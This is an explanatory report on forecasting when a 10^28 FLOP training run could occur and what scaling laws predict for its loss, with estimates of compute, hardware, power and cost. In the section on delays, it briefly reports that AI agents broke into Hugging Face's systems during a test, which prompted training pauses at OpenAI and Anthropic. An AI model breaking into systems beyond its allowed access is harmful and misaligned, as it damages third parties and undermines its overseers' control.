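# What a 10^28 FLOP training run could do: forecasting AI capabilities from compute scaling, and why the forecasts are unreliable

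## What is a 10^28 FLOP training run, and when could one happen?

A training run produces an AI model. Computers process a large body of data in batches, and the training software adjusts the model after each batch to improve its output. Researchers measure a run's size, or training compute, by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. A run of 10^28 FLOP would use about 500 times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 20 times as much as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. No developer has announced a run of that size, though OpenAI's chip supplier has described plans for a cluster that could carry one out.

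The models discussed here are large language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or fragments of words). They store what they learn in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen in training. In pre-training, traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers track its progress by its loss, the average error of those predictions on text kept out of training, measured in nats per token. A lower loss is better. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to favor the kinds of attempts that score well.

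### Counting the operations

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives the compute of pre-training:

C ≈ 6ND

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute, explains the 6 in *Estimation*. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. A developer who trains on the same data twice counts the tokens twice.

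Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published its details. It has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch's figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP corresponds to training on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A 10^28 FLOP run could use 10 trillion parameters and about 170 trillion tokens, though it is doubtful that so much good text exists.

Many large models now use a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. The formula still holds if N counts only these active parameters. Such a model can have many more parameters in total than you would guess from its training compute.

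### How outsiders estimate compute

Developers used to publish parameter and token counts. The leading American ones now rarely do, so most figures for frontier models come from outside estimates.

When N and D are unknown, the next best method is to multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. The two methods give consistent results for Llama 3.1. Epoch reports that Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the peak total is close to 10^26 FLOP. The 3.8×10^25 FLOP estimated from N and D therefore implies a utilisation of 38%, which is within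 Epoch's range.

GPT-4's training compute can only be estimated by the second method, using leaked inputs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to which OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. At about one-third utilisation, that gives the usual figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

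When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across all benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method on models of known compute that it had left out of the fit, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

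This third method has two drawbacks for forecasting. It fails for models that reason at length before they answer, because the extra inference compute (compute used to answer, after training) also raises their scores. And researchers can't use its estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates are themselves based on scores. Epoch tells its users to exclude these estimates from any such analysis.

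Estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely depending on the method. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch estimates 6.4×10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores. If OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for three months, which was within reach of the largest developers at the time, the hardware method gives roughly 3×10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 6×10^26 at 8-bit, about five to ten times Epoch's estimate.

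Epoch labels a compute estimate "Confident" if the true value should lie within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each as a 90% interval. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, which implies a range from 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP. The upper end is higher than the estimate for Grok 4. Leaked chip counts make an error that large unlikely, but the estimates in the table below are still rough, and small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

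The newest model in this progression is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to give its size or architecture but called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave about the same number and specified the Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The New York Times gave a figure of "nearly an octillion" calculations for the model, or just under 10^27, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

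That figure is plausible. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would perform 10^27 operations in about 58 days at 8-bit precision, or 116 days at 16-bit. But this doesn't confirm the figure, because the same chips could perform more than 3×10^27 operations in six months at 8-bit.

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate | 10^28 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | leaked hardware and duration | 480x |
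| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | published N and D | 260x |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | benchmark scores | 160x |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | cluster size and training time | 22x |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | comparison with related models | 67x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | Epoch's summary figure | 20x |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | just under 10^27 | newspaper figure, second-hand | just over 10x |

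Training compute does not rise with every release. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, used less than GPT-4.5, as the company moved its effort towards post-training.

No training run above 10^27 FLOP has been publicly confirmed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether such a run will happen by 1 June 2027. The answer depends on a statement from the developer or, if there is none, an estimate from Epoch. The rules make no distinction based on Epoch's confidence labels, so a speculative estimate, accurate only to within a factor of 31, could decide the answer. The newspaper's figure for Astra would not count, and it is below the threshold anyway.

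### What hardware the run would need

A Blackwell GPU holds two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Each die performs about 2.5×10^15 operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Take 800,000 dies, or 400,000 GPUs:

- Peak speed: 800,000 × 2.5×10^15 = 2×10^21 FLOP a second.
- Speed at 40% utilisation: 8×10^20 FLOP a second.
- Time to 10^28: 10^28 ÷ (8×10^20) = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

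These chips and their networking equipment draw about 1 gigawatt (GW), the output of a large nuclear reactor. The run takes 193 days at 30% utilisation and 116 days at 50%.

The length of the run also depends on the number format. Blackwell chips are half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, so the run would last 290 days at 16-bit. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles its FLOP on the same chips in the same time. Part of the factor of 500 between GPT-4 and a future 10^28 run will come from that switch rather than from additional work done by the model.

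Astra's cluster of 100,000 GPUs is too small, since a 10^28 FLOP run would take it about 580 days. But Huang also spoke of plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor, the same number as in the calculation above. According to *GPT 6*, a running log of statements about the model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in March 2026 that the company was training at its first site in Abilene, Texas. The plans for Abilene total about 400,000 GPUs.

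Other sites are in the same range. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s and 1.1 GW of electricity. If its chips matched the H100's 8-bit speed and worked only on one training run, they would reach 10^28 FLOP in about seven months. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, at 16-bit precision. That is 4.7×10^27 FLOP a month, or 10^28 in a little over two months.

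The machines needed for a 10^28 FLOP training run either exist or are coming. It is harder to predict when a developer will use that many of them to train one model.

### Two routes to a date

The simplest forecast extends the trend. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. As of September 2026, its summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A 10^28 FLOP run would be 20 times larger, and growth of 5x a year would take log 20 ÷ log 5 = 1.86 years to reach it. Counting from July 2025, that would be May 2027. Growth of 6x a year would give March 2027, and 4x would give September 2027.

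The six-month range reflects only uncertainty about the growth rate. The starting point is just as uncertain, and the growth rate itself depends on which models are in the sample. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that the compute of record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than 11x a year. Researchers who looked at a broader set of models in 2022 found a doubling time of about six months, or 4x a year.

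Recent releases have also fallen behind the trend. At 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run should have reached 10^27 FLOP around December 2025 and 3×10^27 by September 2026. If the newspaper's figure is right, Astra used a third of that. Growth from GPT-4 to Astra then works out to about 3x a year, which is below Epoch's interval. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and some developer may have done a larger run that isn't publicly known. But starting the same 4x-to-6x growth from Astra instead of Grok 4 puts a 10^28 run between December 2027 and May 2028. At 3x a year, it would happen in October 2028.

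The other route ignores past models and builds up from electric power. It needs a guess at how much computing capacity a leading developer controls, and another at how much of it goes into a single pre-training run. Suppose a developer had 1 to 2 GW at the end of 2025, has 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and will have 10 GW at the end of 2027. Suppose also that it gives somewhat under a third of this to its largest run, and that the run lasts three months in FP8 at 40% utilisation. Then:

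| Models released in | Power for the run | Hardware | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | about 200,000 H100s | 1.3×10^27 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | about 800,000 Blackwell dies | 6×10^27 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | about 2.4 million Blackwell dies | 2×10^28 |

On this path, a 10^28 run falls between the 2027 models and the 2028 models. The first row deserves particular caution because it is inferred from the size of the clusters that existed in late 2025, and no developer has disclosed such a figure. The later rows depend on construction plans, which tend to slip.

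The two routes differ mostly because of their compute levels in 2026 and the assumed length of the run. By the middle of 2026, the trend line from Grok 4 stands at about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, roughly double the 1.3×10^27 in the table, which puts it about five months ahead at 5x growth a year. The rest of the difference comes from the length of the run. The power-based calculation assumes the 1 GW cluster of 2027 trains for only three months, which yields 6×10^27 FLOP, but in five months the same cluster would reach 10^28. Growth rates explain little of the difference, since the power-based path also grows by 4.6x from 2026 to 2027 and slows to 3.3x only after that.

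The evidence from Astra and the growth of data centres both fit the power-based path better. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. If the largest run grows as fast as the largest site, it would reach 20 times Grok 4's training compute in January 2028. To meet the early end of the trend forecast, a release in March 2027, a 145-day run would have to start by early October 2026, and even that would leave no time for post-training or safety tests. A release between late 2027 and mid-2028 is the better guess.

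The run itself could finish well before that. Brockman recalls in the Stratechery interview that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and OpenAI released it about six months later. The public may not learn of the first 10^28 run until half a year after it ends, and may then have to wait for an estimate of its size.

Other models would probably reach 10^28 FLOP soon after the first. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median of 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Both studies were meant to inform regulation, since the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to single out models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch's projection also counts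 models near the size of the largest run, which is more useful for estimating how many could exceed 10^28 FLOP. In its median scenario for 2030, 11 notable models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, so all 11 would exceed 10^28 FLOP if the largest run had reached at least 10^29. In the conservative scenario, where investment stalls, only three models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

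### What could delay it

Physical limits do not rule the run out. In 2024 Epoch went through the constraints on training at the end of the decade and estimated the largest run that each would permit:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across a network of US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
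| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time that signals need to pass through the model and between chips. It limits how quickly the steps of a run can follow one another, however many chips are used. Epoch concluded that runs of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 and that power would be the first limit reached. A run of 10^28 FLOP is at or below the bottom of the range for every limit. The limits still affect when it could happen, because a campus that opens a year late delays the run by a year.

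Local opposition is one way that could happen. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water and the environment, and expect data centres to be a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections.

The same reporters cite Epoch's count of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, of which 400,000 GPUs would be only 2%. But the supply is growing more slowly than training runs are. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024. Runs that grow at 5x a year must use a growing share of the chips, or last longer. This can continue for a few years because the developers who train the largest models own or rent a modest part of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*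 estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Money looks like less of an obstacle than it did. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle campus at $35 billion. The campus would need seven months for a 10^28 run, which would cost about $5 billion if the capital cost is spread over four years, before electricity and staff. That is far above the hundreds of millions that Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave in 2025 as the cost of the most advanced models, but it is affordable on current budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch's estimate, and its spending is growing about 4x a year.

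That growth depends on investors and customers, however. In Epoch's conservative scenario, developers are disappointed by the results from clusters already under construction and limit the largest cluster in 2030 to $30 billion, compared with $200 billion in the median scenario. At New Carlisle's price per gigawatt, $30 billion would still buy most of a gigawatt, so that limit would be more likely to delay a 10^28 run than prevent it.

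The main drawback of the run is that the developer couldn't use the chips for anything else while it lasted. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, made this point to Transformer about a run a tenth the size. By his estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, and a 10^27 FLOP run would have tied up about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips to serve its users and run experiments. OpenAI now has many more chips but also more users, and Epoch's researchers reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer can therefore own a gigawatt of chips long before it decides to use them on one model for five months.

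A developer also can't make up for a small cluster by training for years, because methods and chips keep improving and a run that starts early has to use older ones. Suppose progress multiplies the value of each dollar spent by e^g every year. If a run must end on a fixed date and lasts T years, its output is proportional to T × e^(−gT), because a longer run has more time but starts with worse technology. This is largest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year. Together these give g = ln(4.05) = 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's median. Its 90% interval is 6 to 14 months.

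A 10^28 FLOP run on 800,000 Blackwell dies fits well within the nine-month limit, which affects the growth of training compute more than it affects this run. Training times have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth of 5x a year drops to about 3.6x unless developers add chips faster.

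In 2026 developers began pausing training voluntarily, a new source of delay. OpenAI announced in August that it had imposed a two-week pause on RL training meant for deployment after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models altogether, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

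That condition sets no date, and outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI will consider it met. A pause may delay the 10^28 run by less than the length of the pause, since builders keep installing chips in the meantime and the developer returns to a larger cluster. A pause is more disruptive if it falls in the middle of a long run, or if regulators make a voluntary pause mandatory.

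## What do scaling laws predict for the loss at 10^28 FLOP?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, training tokens or compute. Researchers train many small models, fit the formula to the results, and use it to estimate the loss of a model they can afford to train only once. The best-known law puts the loss of a 10^28 FLOP model at 1.74 or 1.84 nats per token, depending on whose fit is used. Both estimates are less than 0.1 nats below what the same fit gives for a run the size of GPT-4's. The models used to fit the law were each trained with at most about 1/200,000 of 10^28 FLOP.

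### The formula

In a power law, one quantity falls by the same factor every time another grows tenfold. The formula is y = k/x^α, where the exponent α sets how fast y falls. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss of language models follows power laws in parameters, tokens and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for parameters was 0.076, so doubling a model's parameter count cut its loss by about 5%.

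A pure power law heads towards zero. The loss of a language model can't get there, because nobody can fully predict text. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that their curves would have to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it in their data. Two years later a team at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

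L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. After "my favourite colour is", the best anyone can do is give odds.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on a limited number of tokens. It shrinks as the data grows.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The five coefficients E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results for simpler settings that suggest exponents around 1/2. Their fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28, so real models improve more slowly than those results suggest.

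### The best use of a fixed budget

A developer with a compute budget C has to choose N and D so that 6ND = C. A larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest loss, and it follows from the formula in a few lines. Replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

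αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the developer should stop adding parameters when 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more tokens. Combining this with 6ND = C gives the two quantities:

- N = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β)
- D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α+β)
- G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Substituting these into the formula shows that the reducible loss of a well-planned run is a power law in compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β). That exponent is 0.15 to 0.18 for the fits discussed below, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

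### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla gave different advice

The exponent a determines how a growing compute budget should be split between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at 0.73, which implies that most new compute should go into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5, which implies that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, each by about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute.

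At 10^21 FLOP, a scale that experiments can reach, the model sizes that Kaplan and Hoffmann recommend are still close, at 4.7 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. Extrapolated to 10^28 FLOP with the same exponents, Kaplan's recommendation is about 600 trillion parameters trained on fewer than 3 trillion tokens, while Hoffmann's is 9 trillion parameters trained on about 180 trillion tokens. The difference in model size grows from less than a factor of two to almost a factor of 70.

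Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much the software changes the model after each batch. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and training works best when the decline ends at about the same time as the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and treated the loss partway through a long run, when the learning rate was still high, as the final loss of a shorter run. Those losses were higher than short runs with schedules matched to their length would have reached, which distorted the estimated value of data. Model size also mattered, because many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million, and the best split appears to shift slightly as models grow.

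Kaplan's team also left the embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers) out of its parameter count, while Hoffmann's team included them. In a small model, this table can be a large share of the total. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted a law both ways and tried to predict the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. Both versions fit the small models well, but the error on the large one was more than four times as large when the parameter count included the embeddings.

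Hoffmann's advice proved better on the main question. The team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60%.

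### The forecast at 10^28

DeepMind's team estimated the best split in three ways. In two of them, the team looked directly for the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget, and both results supported the ratio used for Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter. In the third, the team fitted the formula above, and the coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size.

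In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's scaling formula. They had no access to DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 usable points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit gave clearly different coefficients from DeepMind's and a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

The original paper contained two mistakes. The fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop before it reached the best answer, as one of the DeepMind authors confirmed. This early stop explains why the paper gave an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take around 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had a little over 400. The paper also printed rounded coefficients, and rounding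 β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The table applies the original coefficients and Epoch's refit to a run of 2×10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, and to one of 10^28 FLOP. The original fit appears twice to show the effect of rounding.

| | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
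| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Best N at 10^28 | 2.6 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Best D at 10^28 | 630 trillion | 480 trillion | 155 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 240 | 140 | 14 |
| Loss at 2×10^25 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Loss at 10^28 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.84 |
| Fall in loss | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The refit column works out as follows:

- C/6 is 1.67×10^27, a is 0.5126 and G is 0.12.
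- N is 0.12 × (1.67×10^27)^0.5126, or 1.08×10^13. D is 1.67×10^27 divided by N, or 1.55×10^14.
- The parameter term is 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.0141, and the data term is 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.0134.
- The loss is 1.8172 + 0.0141 + 0.0134 = 1.845.

A fall of 0.06 to 0.08 nats means that the probability the model gives the correct next token rises by about 6% to 8%, as a geometric average. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.03 to 0.05 nats lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. Predicting a test score from a loss is a separate step, and it is harder than predicting the loss.

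A more serious problem is that the two fits in the table disagree about the loss at 10^28 FLOP by 0.10 nats, which is more than the improvement either predicts from 500 times as much compute. Both describe the small models reasonably well and differ by only 0.01 nats at 10^21 FLOP, where there is data, but nothing in the original experiments could settle which is closer at 10^28. The refit deserves more trust because it matches the data better and agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. Scaled to 10^28 FLOP, those two methods imply a model with about 8 or 9 trillion parameters trained on 190 to 220 trillion tokens.

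Moderate errors in the split between parameters and training data barely change the loss. If the refit is right, a developer who follows the original fit would use 3.5 trillion parameters instead of the optimal 11 trillion, and the loss would rise by only 0.002. A developer can therefore train a smaller model that is cheaper to run without raising the loss much. A much larger error matters more. On the refit, a 10^28 FLOP run with Kaplan's 600 trillion parameters would reach roughly the same loss as a well-planned 10^26 FLOP run, wasting about 99% of the compute.

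These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data. DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments ranged from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and 10^28 is over three million times the upper end. Even training the team's largest model, with about 16 billion parameters, on its largest dataset, of 500 billion tokens, would have used only 5×10^22 FLOP. The only two large runs available as a check were Chinchilla and Gopher, which each used 5.8×10^23 FLOP, about 1/17,000 of 10^28. The team had no runs between those two and its smaller experiments.

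### What OpenAI managed with GPT-4

The best evidence that long extrapolations can work comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the floor and b is negative, to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most 1/10,000 of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company used this law to predict the final loss, without looking at any partial results. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate, but shows the result only in a chart and gives no figure for the error.

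If GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP, the largest model in that fit used no more than about 2×10^21. Extrapolating to 10^28 by the same factor of 10,000 would require runs of 10^24, and leading developers have since done far larger ones. A developer with its own results at 10^26 would have to extrapolate by a factor of only 100, so its forecast of the loss should be much better than anything outsiders can get from the Chinchilla data.

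OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's loss is limited evidence, though. The company was reporting on its own work, and a developer whose prediction failed might not publish it. OpenAI also measured the loss on its internal code, and it chose to predict loss partly because loss is less noisy than other measures. The small models behind the prediction shared GPT-4's training methods, which OpenAI had designed to behave predictably at every size. Someone who fits a scaling law to one developer's models and applies it to another's lacks this advantage.

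OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short Python functions, as measured by a set of programming problems called HumanEval. It found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a given group of problems falls as a power law in compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. The published chart shows a close match for the third-easiest group. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

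The exclusions were necessary because the method can't extrapolate from a pass rate of zero, which is what the small models score on problems they never solve. This limits what we can infer from the HumanEval result about a 10^28 FLOP model, since the abilities people most want to forecast are often those that current models lack.

The same report includes a task on which the trend reversed. Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, whatever the outcome. Earlier models had got worse at it as they grew, and it had won a place in a competition for tasks with that property. Extending the trend from the smaller models would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4. Instead, GPT-4 did much better, while its loss followed the predicted curve.

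### The floor is the least certain part

At 10^28 FLOP, the irreducible term E makes up 97% of the predicted loss on the original fit and over 98% on the refit, so a forecast of the loss at that scale is mostly a forecast of E. Nobody has trained a model whose loss is close to E, so researchers have to infer E from a slight bend in the curve at much higher losses. At 10^21 FLOP, the reducible loss is still about 0.5 or 0.6 nats.

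The inference is weak because a high E with large exponents fits the data about as well as a low E with small exponents, as long as the measured losses are well above both values of E. The two Chinchilla fits differ in roughly this way. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, which is as large as the entire reducible loss their fit predicts at 10^28 FLOP.

The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues has no floor term, E, and predicts that loss will fall from 1.43 nats at 2×10^25 FLOP to 1.05 at 10^28. Their text and tokens differ from DeepMind's, so the loss levels aren't comparable, but the fall of 0.38 nats is about five times what the Chinchilla formula predicts. The difference comes from assuming that loss has no floor, which could not be tested with the early data.

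More recent data hasn't settled where the floor is. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same 117 training runs on programming code. The Chinchilla formula gives a floor of 0.22 nats with an average error of 1.03%, while a more flexible formula gives a floor of zero with an average error of 0.82%. *Scaling Laws for Code* takes the second result as a hint that there may be no ceiling on performance. A safer reading is that these runs are not enough to determine the floor, since both formulas fit them closely but give different floors. A loss of exactly zero is also hard to believe, because some choices in code, such as variable names, are partly arbitrary.

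### How large the errors are when someone checks

That more flexible formula is Farseer, which Li and colleagues at the Chinese company StepFun developed by training about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on H100 chips. They began by testing the Chinchilla formula, measuring how much the loss of a model of fixed size falls when the data grows by a factor of √2. Under the formula, the floor and the parameter term cancel out of this difference, so the improvement should be the same for models of every size, but it varied systematically with size.

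Farseer therefore lets the effect of data depend on the model:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

Here U, B and A are functions of N, and the formula has nine coefficients, compared with five in Chinchilla's. Li and colleagues fitted both formulas to models of 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of larger runs, including one with 25 billion parameters. Farseer's predictions were off by 0.50% on average, and the Chinchilla formula's by 2.68%.

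These errors are small by most standards, but so is the predicted gain. An error of 2.68% on a loss of 1.84 is 0.05 nats, close to the whole improvement the refit predicts between GPT-4's scale and 10^28. That error was for a model only four times larger than the largest in the fit. Some of the error would cancel when comparing two large models, because the formula would probably be wrong about both in the same direction. The formula tends to overestimate the loss for large datasets. If that continues, a 10^28 model would have a somewhat lower loss than the table shows.

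Errors also grow as the extrapolation gets longer. When Li and colleagues predicted the loss of models with 6.4 billion parameters from a Farseer fit that went up to 5.4 billion, the error was 0.06%. When the fit stopped at 1.9 billion, the error was 0.6%. They saw no upward trend in the errors across their test models of 3, 6.5 and 25 billion parameters, but all of those are far smaller than a model with trillions.

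Farseer can't simply replace the Chinchilla formula at 10^28 FLOP. With its published coefficients, the exponent on data falls from 0.42 for the smallest model in the fit to 0.21 for the largest. At 10 trillion parameters it would be 0.01, so doubling the tokens would shrink the data term by less than 1%. No experiment supports that, and it is probably an artifact of extrapolating too far beyond the fitted models. The fit is also sensitive to the fitting method. Fitting Farseer with standard regression, the method used for Chinchilla, gave errors about ten times larger than Farseer's own step-by-step procedure.

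*Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula and tests it on the Farseer models, among others. When fitted to the full set of runs, the new formula has about half the Chinchilla formula's error within the range of the data (0.41 against 0.77 on the paper's measure). Far outside that range, their errors are nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. When the fit uses an L-shaped subset of the runs, the new formula is far better at long range, with an error of 1.57 against 9.82. How well a formula extrapolates therefore depends heavily on which small models it is fitted to, and a better fit to those models doesn't guarantee a better extrapolation.

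### When the slope changes

Every forecast so far assumes that the exponents stay the same up to 10^28 FLOP. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues (2022) studied curves whose slope changes along the way. Their formula joins several power laws end to end, with gradual or sharp transitions called breaks. They report that the formula extrapolates well and usually needs only a few breaks. The small number matters because a formula with enough breaks could match almost any smooth curve, which would make it useless for prediction.

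But a fit can place a break only where the data contains some trace of it. If the slope changes at 10^27 and every run in the fit is below 10^24, this formula has no advantage over the others. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations remain inherently uncertain even with such flexible curves, and that a single best estimate hides this. The formula also transfers poorly between kinds of models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used it to predict accuracy on tests and found errors about four times larger for unfamiliar model families than for new runs of familiar ones, even though they supplied the true loss.

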